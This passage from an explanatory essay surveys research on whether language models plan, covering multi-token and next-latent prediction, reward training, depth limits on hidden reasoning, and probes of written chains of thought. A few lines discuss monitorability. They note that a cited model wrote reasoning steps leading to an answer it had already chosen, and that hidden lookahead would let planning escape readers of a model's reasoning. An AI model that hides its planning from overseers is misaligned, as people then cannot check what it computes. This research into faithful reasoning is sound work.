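−(1/k) [log p₁(xₜ₊₁) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ)]

where k is the number of tokens to predict and each p comes from a separate output of a shared network. If k is 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction.

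Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tried this on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. Models trained with next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent accuracy however many examples they saw. With k = 2, accuracy reached 100 percent after training on 500,000 examples. Both kinds of model wrote one token at a time in the test, so the improvement must have come from training. This is good evidence for Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that the fault lies in the training method.

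The shortcut is only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues also used binary trees, in which each step towards the goal requires a choice between two branches, so the previous node no longer reveals the next one. Next-token prediction now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

To find out why, the researchers analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two paths of three nodes. Suppose the connections are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the goal is 0 and the start is 3. The model receives the connections, then the goal, then the start:

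3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The correct next node is 6. In the first layer, each position learns to copy the token just before it. The last position copies 0, the goal, and the position holding 0 in the list of connections copies 6. In the second layer, the last position attends to the 0 in the list because it matches the goal, and retrieves the 6 stored with it.

Next-token prediction doesn't find this solution because, at first, the second layer averages over all positions. Training can improve that average by directing the first layer to positions where the answer might be. The answer is never just before the last token, where the goal always is, so the first layer learns not to attend to the goal. Multi-token prediction adds a second prediction, which in this example is the goal itself. The simplified network makes this prediction directly from the first layer, so that layer learns to attend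 to the goal.

The proof covers only this small network, with some weights fixed and the two layers trained one after the other. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs.

Conventional planning programs also sometimes work backward from a goal, but they usually have to choose between alternatives. In a star graph or a tree, each node has at most one parent, so a network working backward has no alternatives to compare. On the search view, it could solve these tasks perfectly without planning.

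Two other tasks have no such simple backward route. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it must choose which variables to make true so that every condition in a list holds. The table shows the percentage of new problems that Huang and colleagues' models solved.

| Tokens predicted during training | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
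| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The benefit is large in one task and small in the other. The scores also don't show how the models found their answers, so the mechanism from the star graphs may not explain these scores.

### Predicting the next activations

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training task to next-token prediction. A small network receives the transformer's final-layer activations at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the final-layer activations at the next position. Training updates both the small network and the transformer to reduce the prediction error. After training, the transformer can generate text without the small network.

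If a model could perfectly predict both the next token and its own next activations, we could start from the activations at one position and generate the rest of the text by alternating the two predictions. Those activations would therefore have to contain everything in the earlier text that helps to predict the rest. Teoh and colleagues call this a belief state. An ordinary transformer has less need to collect this information in one place, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens.

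On three sizes of star graph, next-latent prediction solved close to 100 percent of problems, while none of the rival methods, including multi-token prediction, succeeded on all three. It also helped with Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, it could write 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, then 720 ÷ 30 = 24. When each method predicted only one step further ahead than ordinary training, next-latent prediction solved 54.8 percent of problems and multi-token prediction 39.2 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for ordinary training. With eight steps, next-latent prediction was only slightly ahead of multi-token prediction, at 58.7 percent to 57.3 percent.

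Most of the arithmetic errors were in the last equation, where models wrote a false result that matched the target. They seem to have chosen their earlier steps without checking whether those steps could lead to the target. Models trained with next-latent prediction made this error less often, which is some evidence that the method improved lookahead and not just arithmetic.

Teoh and colleagues also trained models on random taxi routes through Manhattan, then replaced three-quarters of the models' turns with random legal ones. The ordinary model still completed a valid route 85 percent of the time, while the models trained with multi-token and next-latent prediction each did so 95 percent of the time. This resembles the test of blocking a robot's usual path, though a model could also recover by looking up a good turn from each new street.

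The gains on ordinary language were much smaller. In models with 1.3 billion weights, next-latent prediction raised the average score on a set of standard tests from 58.8 to 59.2 percent and made next-token predictions slightly worse. Those tests are mostly multiple-choice questions, which may not require much planning. Even so, there is little evidence so far that fixing the star-graph failure greatly improves a language model.

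### What does a reward add?

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical analysis to compare training on examples with reinforcement learning. A model receives a start and a goal on a map of nodes and has to write a path between them. Unlike a star graph, the map stays the same from one problem to the next and isn't in the prompt, so the model has to learn it from other paths.

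The analysis assumes that the model chooses the next node k using only the goal g and its current node c. Let N(g, c, k) be the number of times the training examples moved from c to k on the way to g. The best possible prediction from those examples gives k the probability

N(g, c, k) / Σ N(g, c, k′)

where the sum runs over every possible next node k′. If ten examples on the way to node 40 passed through node 12, and seven of them went on to node 31, the model should give 31 a probability of 70 percent. If no example on the way to 40 passed through 12, the formula says nothing about what to do there. This is true even if other examples show that 12 leads to 31 and that 31 leads to 40.

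Wang and colleagues then considered policy gradient, the type of reinforcement learning used in most reward training of language models. The model writes answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If correct paths receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, this has the same effect as training on the correct paths the model just wrote. The benefit comes from exploration, in which the model sometimes writes a correct path missing from the examples and learns from it. In experiments with a small transformer, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while further training on the original examples reduced it.

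This makes the two methods less different. An agent learns from the consequences of its choices, but here the consequences only determine which of its own answers become training examples. On a star graph, each problem has one correct path, and teacher forcing already trains on it, so rewarding correct answers might do little to help the model learn the first step. The reward could help more if the model could write intermediate steps, because it might learn to write the path backwards first, which leads to a correct answer.

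But reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of paths a model writes. If two paths are equally good and the model happens to write one more often, training makes that path more likely, and the reward does not correct the imbalance. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model kept losing variety after it had learned to solve every training problem, until it wrote only one path for each pair of nodes. Its accuracy on new pairs eventually fell too. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In this experiment, the penalty preserved variety but limited accuracy.

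Q-learning, which learns a value for each possible next node, avoided this loss when the model received a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for using connections that don't exist. The values of all the correct next nodes then converged to the same number. Q-learning failed almost entirely when the model received a reward only for a complete correct path.

Wang and colleagues call the whole task planning, but by their own assumption the model could use a table that lists a next node for each pair of goal and current node. The stored-value agent in the two-door room also found good routes this way. Their theory explains well how rewards can improve such a table, but it can't show whether rewards teach a network to look ahead.

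### Systems that mix the two methods

Some networks learn from rewards to represent their own future moves. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent learned from rewards alone, and changing its representation of future moves changed its route. Leela's policy network also looks ahead, but it learned by matching the results of tree searches.

Decision Transformer (2021) applies sequence prediction to problems usually handled with reinforcement learning. It trains on records of past behaviour that list each action with the state in which it was taken and the total reward that followed. The user specifies a desired total reward, and the model predicts the action that would normally come next in a record with that total.

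In the two-door room, the network's training records would show a total of 1 after the left door and 10 after the right door, ignoring the discount. If someone asks for a total of 10, the network goes right without having to simulate the corridor. If the rewards are then swapped, it still goes right until it trains on new records. The network might learn to look ahead in a harder environment, but the method doesn't require it.

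Trajectory Transformer, also from 2021, learns to predict states and rewards as well as actions. To choose an action, it searches by extending several possible futures step by step, keeping those with the highest predicted reward, and then takes the first action of the best one. On the search view, the whole system plans, although its network was trained only to predict the next element of recorded sequences. Whether a system plans can therefore depend more on how it uses its network than on how the network was trained.

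Most current language models learn first from text and then from rewards. In some cases the text stage includes multi-token prediction, as Huang and colleagues note of DeepSeek-V3. The two stages favor different behavior, because predicting text well requires spreading probability over all the ways an author might continue, while earning reward requires only one continuation that works.

*Predicting vs. Acting* found signs of this trade-off in models trained on human preferences. They got worse at predicting ordinary text, and they reused phrases from one answer to the next. The study suggests that these phrases are a scaffold, which would make them a kind of plan if the model represented a phrase in advance and prepared for it. But Wang and colleagues' result suggests a simpler possibility, that reward training makes the model repeat whatever succeeded and lose the alternatives.

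### Before and after further training

Nainani and colleagues come closest to comparing planning inside a language model before and after such training. They also applied their test for planning to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had learned only to predict text. They found that it often planned code too, but sometimes planned for the wrong token.

In the problem about tetrahedral numbers, both the base and instruction-tuned versions had features for the "2" in the correct formula. The base version also had features for a minus sign and wrote a wrong formula containing one. When the researchers suppressed the minus features, it wrote the correct formula. In another problem, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The instruction-tuned version prepared to sort the digits, while the base version prepared to write "max" and never sorted them. Suppressing the features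 for "sort" in the tuned version made it fail in the same way.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. Their evidence that it refines planning is thin. They describe only two failures in detail, and they chose the problems because the tuned version could solve them, which puts the base version at a disadvantage. Showing that tuning doesn't create planning takes only a few clear cases of planning in the base version. If their test is sound, training on text was enough to produce some planning.

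Their comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning from the rest of the model's further training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that, in mathematical reasoning, reinforcement learning often beats training on worked solutions, but the better answers could come from improvements in the written steps without any change in latent planning. No one seems to have published a study that runs the same tests for latent planning on one language model immediately before and after reinforcement learning, so we don't know whether rewards give language models new plans or make them better at choosing among plans they could already form.

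## How far ahead can a network plan without writing the plan down?

The star-graph experiments showed that some kinds of training prevent a network from learning to look ahead. Even when training succeeds, the network's structure limits how far it can look ahead without writing anything down.

In the star graph with the correct path 5, 8, 41, 16, a network that works backward from 16 has to find 41 before it can find 8. More attention heads would let it look up more connections at once, but the second lookup would still depend on the first. In a transformer, a step that depends on an earlier result usually needs a later layer. A network can use fewer layers by joining short stretches of every path at the same time, but longer paths still need more layers, and the number of layers per token is fixed. A recurrent network can run the same layers again before it acts, as Bush and colleagues'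 Sokoban agent does.

### How many steps can training discover?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far language models can trace a star graph in a single pass. The model receives the shuffled connections, the start and the goal, and must name only the first node on the correct path. Since it never sees the later nodes as part of an answer, it can't learn the shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan described. All the paths are equally long and the node numbers are random, so nothing near the start shows which path is right.

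A graph's depth is the number of nodes after the start on each path, so the example above has a depth of 3. The researchers left out depth 2, where a model only has to name the node connected to the goal.

Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth to test whether a network can discover the whole method for tracing paths when it learns only from correct final answers. A network that sees easy and hard graphs together can learn to trace short paths first and then extend the method. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers trained this way could trace at least 15 steps.

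To compare graphs with different numbers of paths, k, they used the score

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. An accuracy of 70 percent gives a score of 0.4 with two paths and 0.67 with ten. A model passed a depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of five values of k, which is a low bar. Fine-tuning in the table means further training on star graphs.

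| Model | Method | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted with three solved examples | 7 |

GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model from March 2026. The researchers switched off its reasoning so that it had to answer directly. They couldn't fine-tune it, so seven is a lower bound on what it could learn.

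The failures were abrupt. Qwen2.5-7B was perfect at depth 3 with any number of paths, but no better than chance at depth 4. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five paths but no better than chance with two or three. Two paths shouldn't be harder than four, so luck in training may have affected the depth at which each model failed.

Small transformers with 16 or 32 layers also stopped at depth 3, so the number of layers doesn't explain the ceiling. In another experiment, the researchers first taught the small eight-layer transformer to write the path backwards, then gradually removed the written steps from its training. It could then trace six steps without writing them, at least when there were only two paths. Eight layers were therefore enough for six steps, but the model had not learned to use them this way when trained on final answers alone.

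A model that had discovered a method could often apply it to deeper graphs. Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on graphs of depth 5, beat guessing up to depth 8, although models trained directly on depths 6, 7 and 8 never beat guessing. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the limit for all their models, though one of their results implies nine for GPT-4o.

When models failed on deeper graphs, they often named a node on the correct path that was too close to the goal, such as 41 instead of 8. Such errors made up 95 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes, which suggests that the network works back from the goal and runs out of steps. In the small transformer, attention also concentrated on the correct path when there were at least three paths and the network could solve the graph. The researchers didn't intervene on that attention, so it is weaker evidence.

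Xu and colleagues conclude that models may have to write down their reasoning for complex tasks, which would make that reasoning more useful for supervisors to read. The results support this only in part. Ordinary text contains both short and long problems, so pretraining may be closer to the mixed training that reached 15 steps than to training at a single depth. GPT-5.4's failure at depth 8 weakens this objection, since the model had ordinary training. But the researchers gave it only 100 problems of each type, and star graphs are an unusual kind of problem. A limit of seven steps would also leave room for short hidden plans, such as choosing "rabbit" and preparing for it, which probably takes fewer steps.

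### How much of its own reasoning does a model anticipate?

A model that writes out its reasoning could still have decided on every step before it starts writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, researchers at Tencent looked for signs of this in Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They had trained the smaller model with rewards to reason briefly and steadily on the study's 12 tasks. They then trained probes to predict the coming tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning at each token of the written reasoning.

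In one task, Parity, the models had to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. They did this by going through the list in writing. After the second-to-last digit, the smaller model's probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. In another task, the models had to determine whether two points lie on the same loop of connections, and the answer became readable only when the model had written out a complete path or loop.

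This is good evidence that the models hadn't worked out these answers in advance. It doesn't rule out that they had done part of the work, because partial work on Parity doesn't improve the chance of a correct answer. Someone who has counted every digit but one still has only an even chance of getting it right.

On questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probes could often read a likely answer within the first few tokens. These early answers were less accurate than the model's answers without written reasoning, so the researchers consider them a rough impression rather than the result of a plan. A probe may also recover less information than the network can use. The researchers still used the early signal to let Qwen3-32B skip its written reasoning when the probe's confidence was very high. The model skipped it on 16.2 percent of the common-sense questions and never on Parity,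 and its average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

The probes for length show how easily one can mistake a property of the question for a plan. On Parity, they predicted the length of the reasoning well from its first tokens, but the length of the list could explain this. The list is in the input, and 40 digits take about twice as long to count as 20. The probes did poorly on the task about loops, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are, which isn't obvious from the input.

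### When does a written plan count as the system's plan?

Written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, gets around the limit on layers because each pass can build on the steps already written. If a model has written "16, 41", it needs only one lookup to get from 41 to 8.

When Xu and colleagues trained language models to write the path backwards from the goal, the models learned the task in about 20 training updates and solved graphs of depth 20 almost perfectly. The models could now store their steps in the text, but they were also trained on the correct steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well they would have discovered the method on their own if they had been free to write but hadn't been given those steps.

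A written plan is the system's own plan only if it guides what the system does next. Researchers can test this by changing the text and letting the model continue. In the star graph with three paths from 5, one path runs through 12 and 7 to the wrong end. Suppose a researcher changes "16, 41" to "16, 7". If the model then writes 12, it is following the written steps. If it writes 8, it has found the answer some other way, and the written steps were not essential.

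Lindsey and colleagues' model failed a test of this kind when it represented an answer first and then wrote steps that led to it. A model is less likely to do this when it can't solve the problem without writing. Xu and colleagues cite work suggesting that written reasoning tends to reflect the model's actual computation in such cases, but they didn't test this themselves.

An agent that writes a list of tasks and then carries them out needs a longer test. Suppose it writes "check the calendar, then book the room", and a researcher changes the second item to "ask Anna to book the room". If the agent still books the room itself, it wasn't using its list. On Bratman's view, the list should also normally keep the agent from accepting tasks that conflict with it.

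### Reasoning that commits too early

An agent can follow a written chain of reasoning and still choose badly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents that reason one step at a time tend to choose whatever looks best immediately. In the two-door room, such an agent would take the reward of 1 behind the left door and never reach the reward of 10 at the end of the corridor.

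Most of their experiments used questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers made sure that a correct route was always available. They kept the language model and the agent's other parts the same and compared four ways of choosing a move:

- Single-step choice takes the move with the best immediate score.
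- Beam search keeps several partial routes, but still ranks them by immediate scores.
- Lookahead simulates a short way past each move before choosing.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, runs a Monte Carlo tree search about three moves deep. A language model compares the simulated routes, and the results update the value of the first move. The agent makes that move and then searches again.

The researchers also built traps, which are moves that score high immediately but lead to a poor result. The accuracy figures below are averages over four language models and two agent designs on one set of complex questions. The other figures combine several question sets.

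| Method | Takes the trap at the first move | Average step of first error | Recovers after first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search picked the traps even more often than single-step choice did. Keeping more routes doesn't help if the same misleading scores decide which ones to keep. The first move also mattered a great deal. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced them to start with the correct move, and all failed when forced to start with a trap.

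These results show that looking ahead prevents a kind of early mistake that a wider search doesn't. They leave open whether written reasoning can be planning, because Wang and colleagues model reasoning as choosing the step with the best immediate score. A model can also write down a possible move, predict where it leads and reject it before acting. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents complete tasks through text commands, an agent trained with rewards to think before acting succeeded 77.4 percent of the time, and an agent without that training succeeded 77.8 percent of the time when FLARE was added. The main comparison used versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

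FLARE commits only to its next move. This is consistent with Bratman's case for sticking to plans. He was defending commitment to a choice that someone has already thought through, so his argument doesn't cover the single-step agents, which commit before evaluating the consequences.

### How well do current models solve planning problems?

Scores from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus failed at Blocks World with misleading action names, are a poor guide to what models can do now. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results for newer models on four sets of planning problems, one of which is Blocks World with misleading names. Without outside help, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 percent of the problems on average, with very little variation between sets. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74.7 percent. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a system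 of agents that uses a formal planning language. That system solved every problem in three of the sets.

The language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have caught up with LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard problems, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). In *Planning in the LLM Era*, a 2026 position paper, Katz, Kokel and colleagues say that GPT-5 only comes close to LAMA in how many problems it solves, does worse when the names are obscured, and uses vastly more computation. They recommend that developers have a language model write a planning program, which people can check once and then run on many problems with little computation.

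Language models can now solve some planning problems, including some that use misleading names. But Gemini's score is less informative than it looks, because the misleading version of Blocks World has been public for years and may have influenced its training. The drop that Katz and colleagues describe also suggests that familiar names still help some models.

These scores don't show where the planning happens. A model that writes a possible plan, checks each action and revises the plan when one fails is predicting and evaluating consequences, so by the search view's definition it is planning in its text. It may do very little of this in a single pass. *Analysis of Optimality* argues that a Blocks World problem amounts to a series of star-graph problems. If so, the limit of about seven hidden steps would make written reasoning important for long problems. But Xu and colleagues chose star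 graphs partly because they think simple rules of thumb can solve some Blocks World problems.

### Adding steps that nobody can read

Engineers can also give a network more steps of computation without having it write anything. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to feed its own final-layer activations back in as extra inputs several times before it writes a token. Each extra position learns to predict a different later token of the correct answer. The extra positions can all attend to one another, so the prediction of a later token can change the prediction of the next one. The model then writes only the next token.

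One example is a small Sudoku puzzle in which the first empty cell could be 1 or 3. A later cell can only be 3, so the first must be 1. A model that has to fill in the first cell immediately may not have worked this out.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four kinds of problem. For comparison, some models received the same number of extra positions filled with a meaningless pause token. The table gives accuracy in percent.

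| Training | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | Logic puzzles | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Next token with pauses | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Hidden lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

Hidden lookahead helped more than extra layers on the small Sudokus. A two-layer model using hidden lookahead reached 89 percent, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer that used about as much computation reached 80 percent.

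Accuracy on the small Sudokus was lower when the extra positions could attend only to earlier ones, so guesses about later cells seem to help with the first. The model often gave some probability to several digits at these positions and became more certain as the lookahead continued. It can therefore keep more than one possibility open, but the researchers didn't test whether it works out the consequences of each.

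The gain in mazes was small, and the method has not worked well in language models so far. When Noci and colleagues added it to two small pretrained models, results on mathematics and logic were mixed and overall about the same as with ordinary training. If it did work in large models, people reading a model's reasoning would see less of its planning.

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* that for some tasks, any policy with too little computing time does far worse than one with more. For other tasks, a policy with less time can be perfect on short problems and still fail on longer ones. They then tested a recurrent network that runs the same block of weights up to ten times before each action.

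One task was a version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. On a 4-by-5 board, the recurrent network with ten repetitions solved 72.3 percent of the training problems. An ordinary deep network solved 0.3 percent, although it had about five times as many weights and used about twice as much computation. The recurrent network also did better in most tests on problems that needed more moves than the training problems. In a task of carrying boxes to targets, both networks eventually solved nearly all the training problems, but the recurrent one learned faster.

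Most of the benefit of more repetitions came from the extra computation, not from the more useful experience that a better agent collects. The researchers tested this by training a second agent entirely on the experience of an agent that ran the block once. The second agent still did much better with five repetitions than with one.

Ghugare and colleagues also estimated how much reward an agent would lose by temporarily switching from five repetitions to one. In the box task, the loss was greatest in the first half of an attempt, when a bad move is hardest to undo, and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their targets. Lookahead should matter most early in an attempt, but any more capable policy would also have an advantage then. They measured rewards, not what the network represents between repetitions, so finding out whether it looks ahead would require probes and interventions like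 those used on the Sokoban agent.
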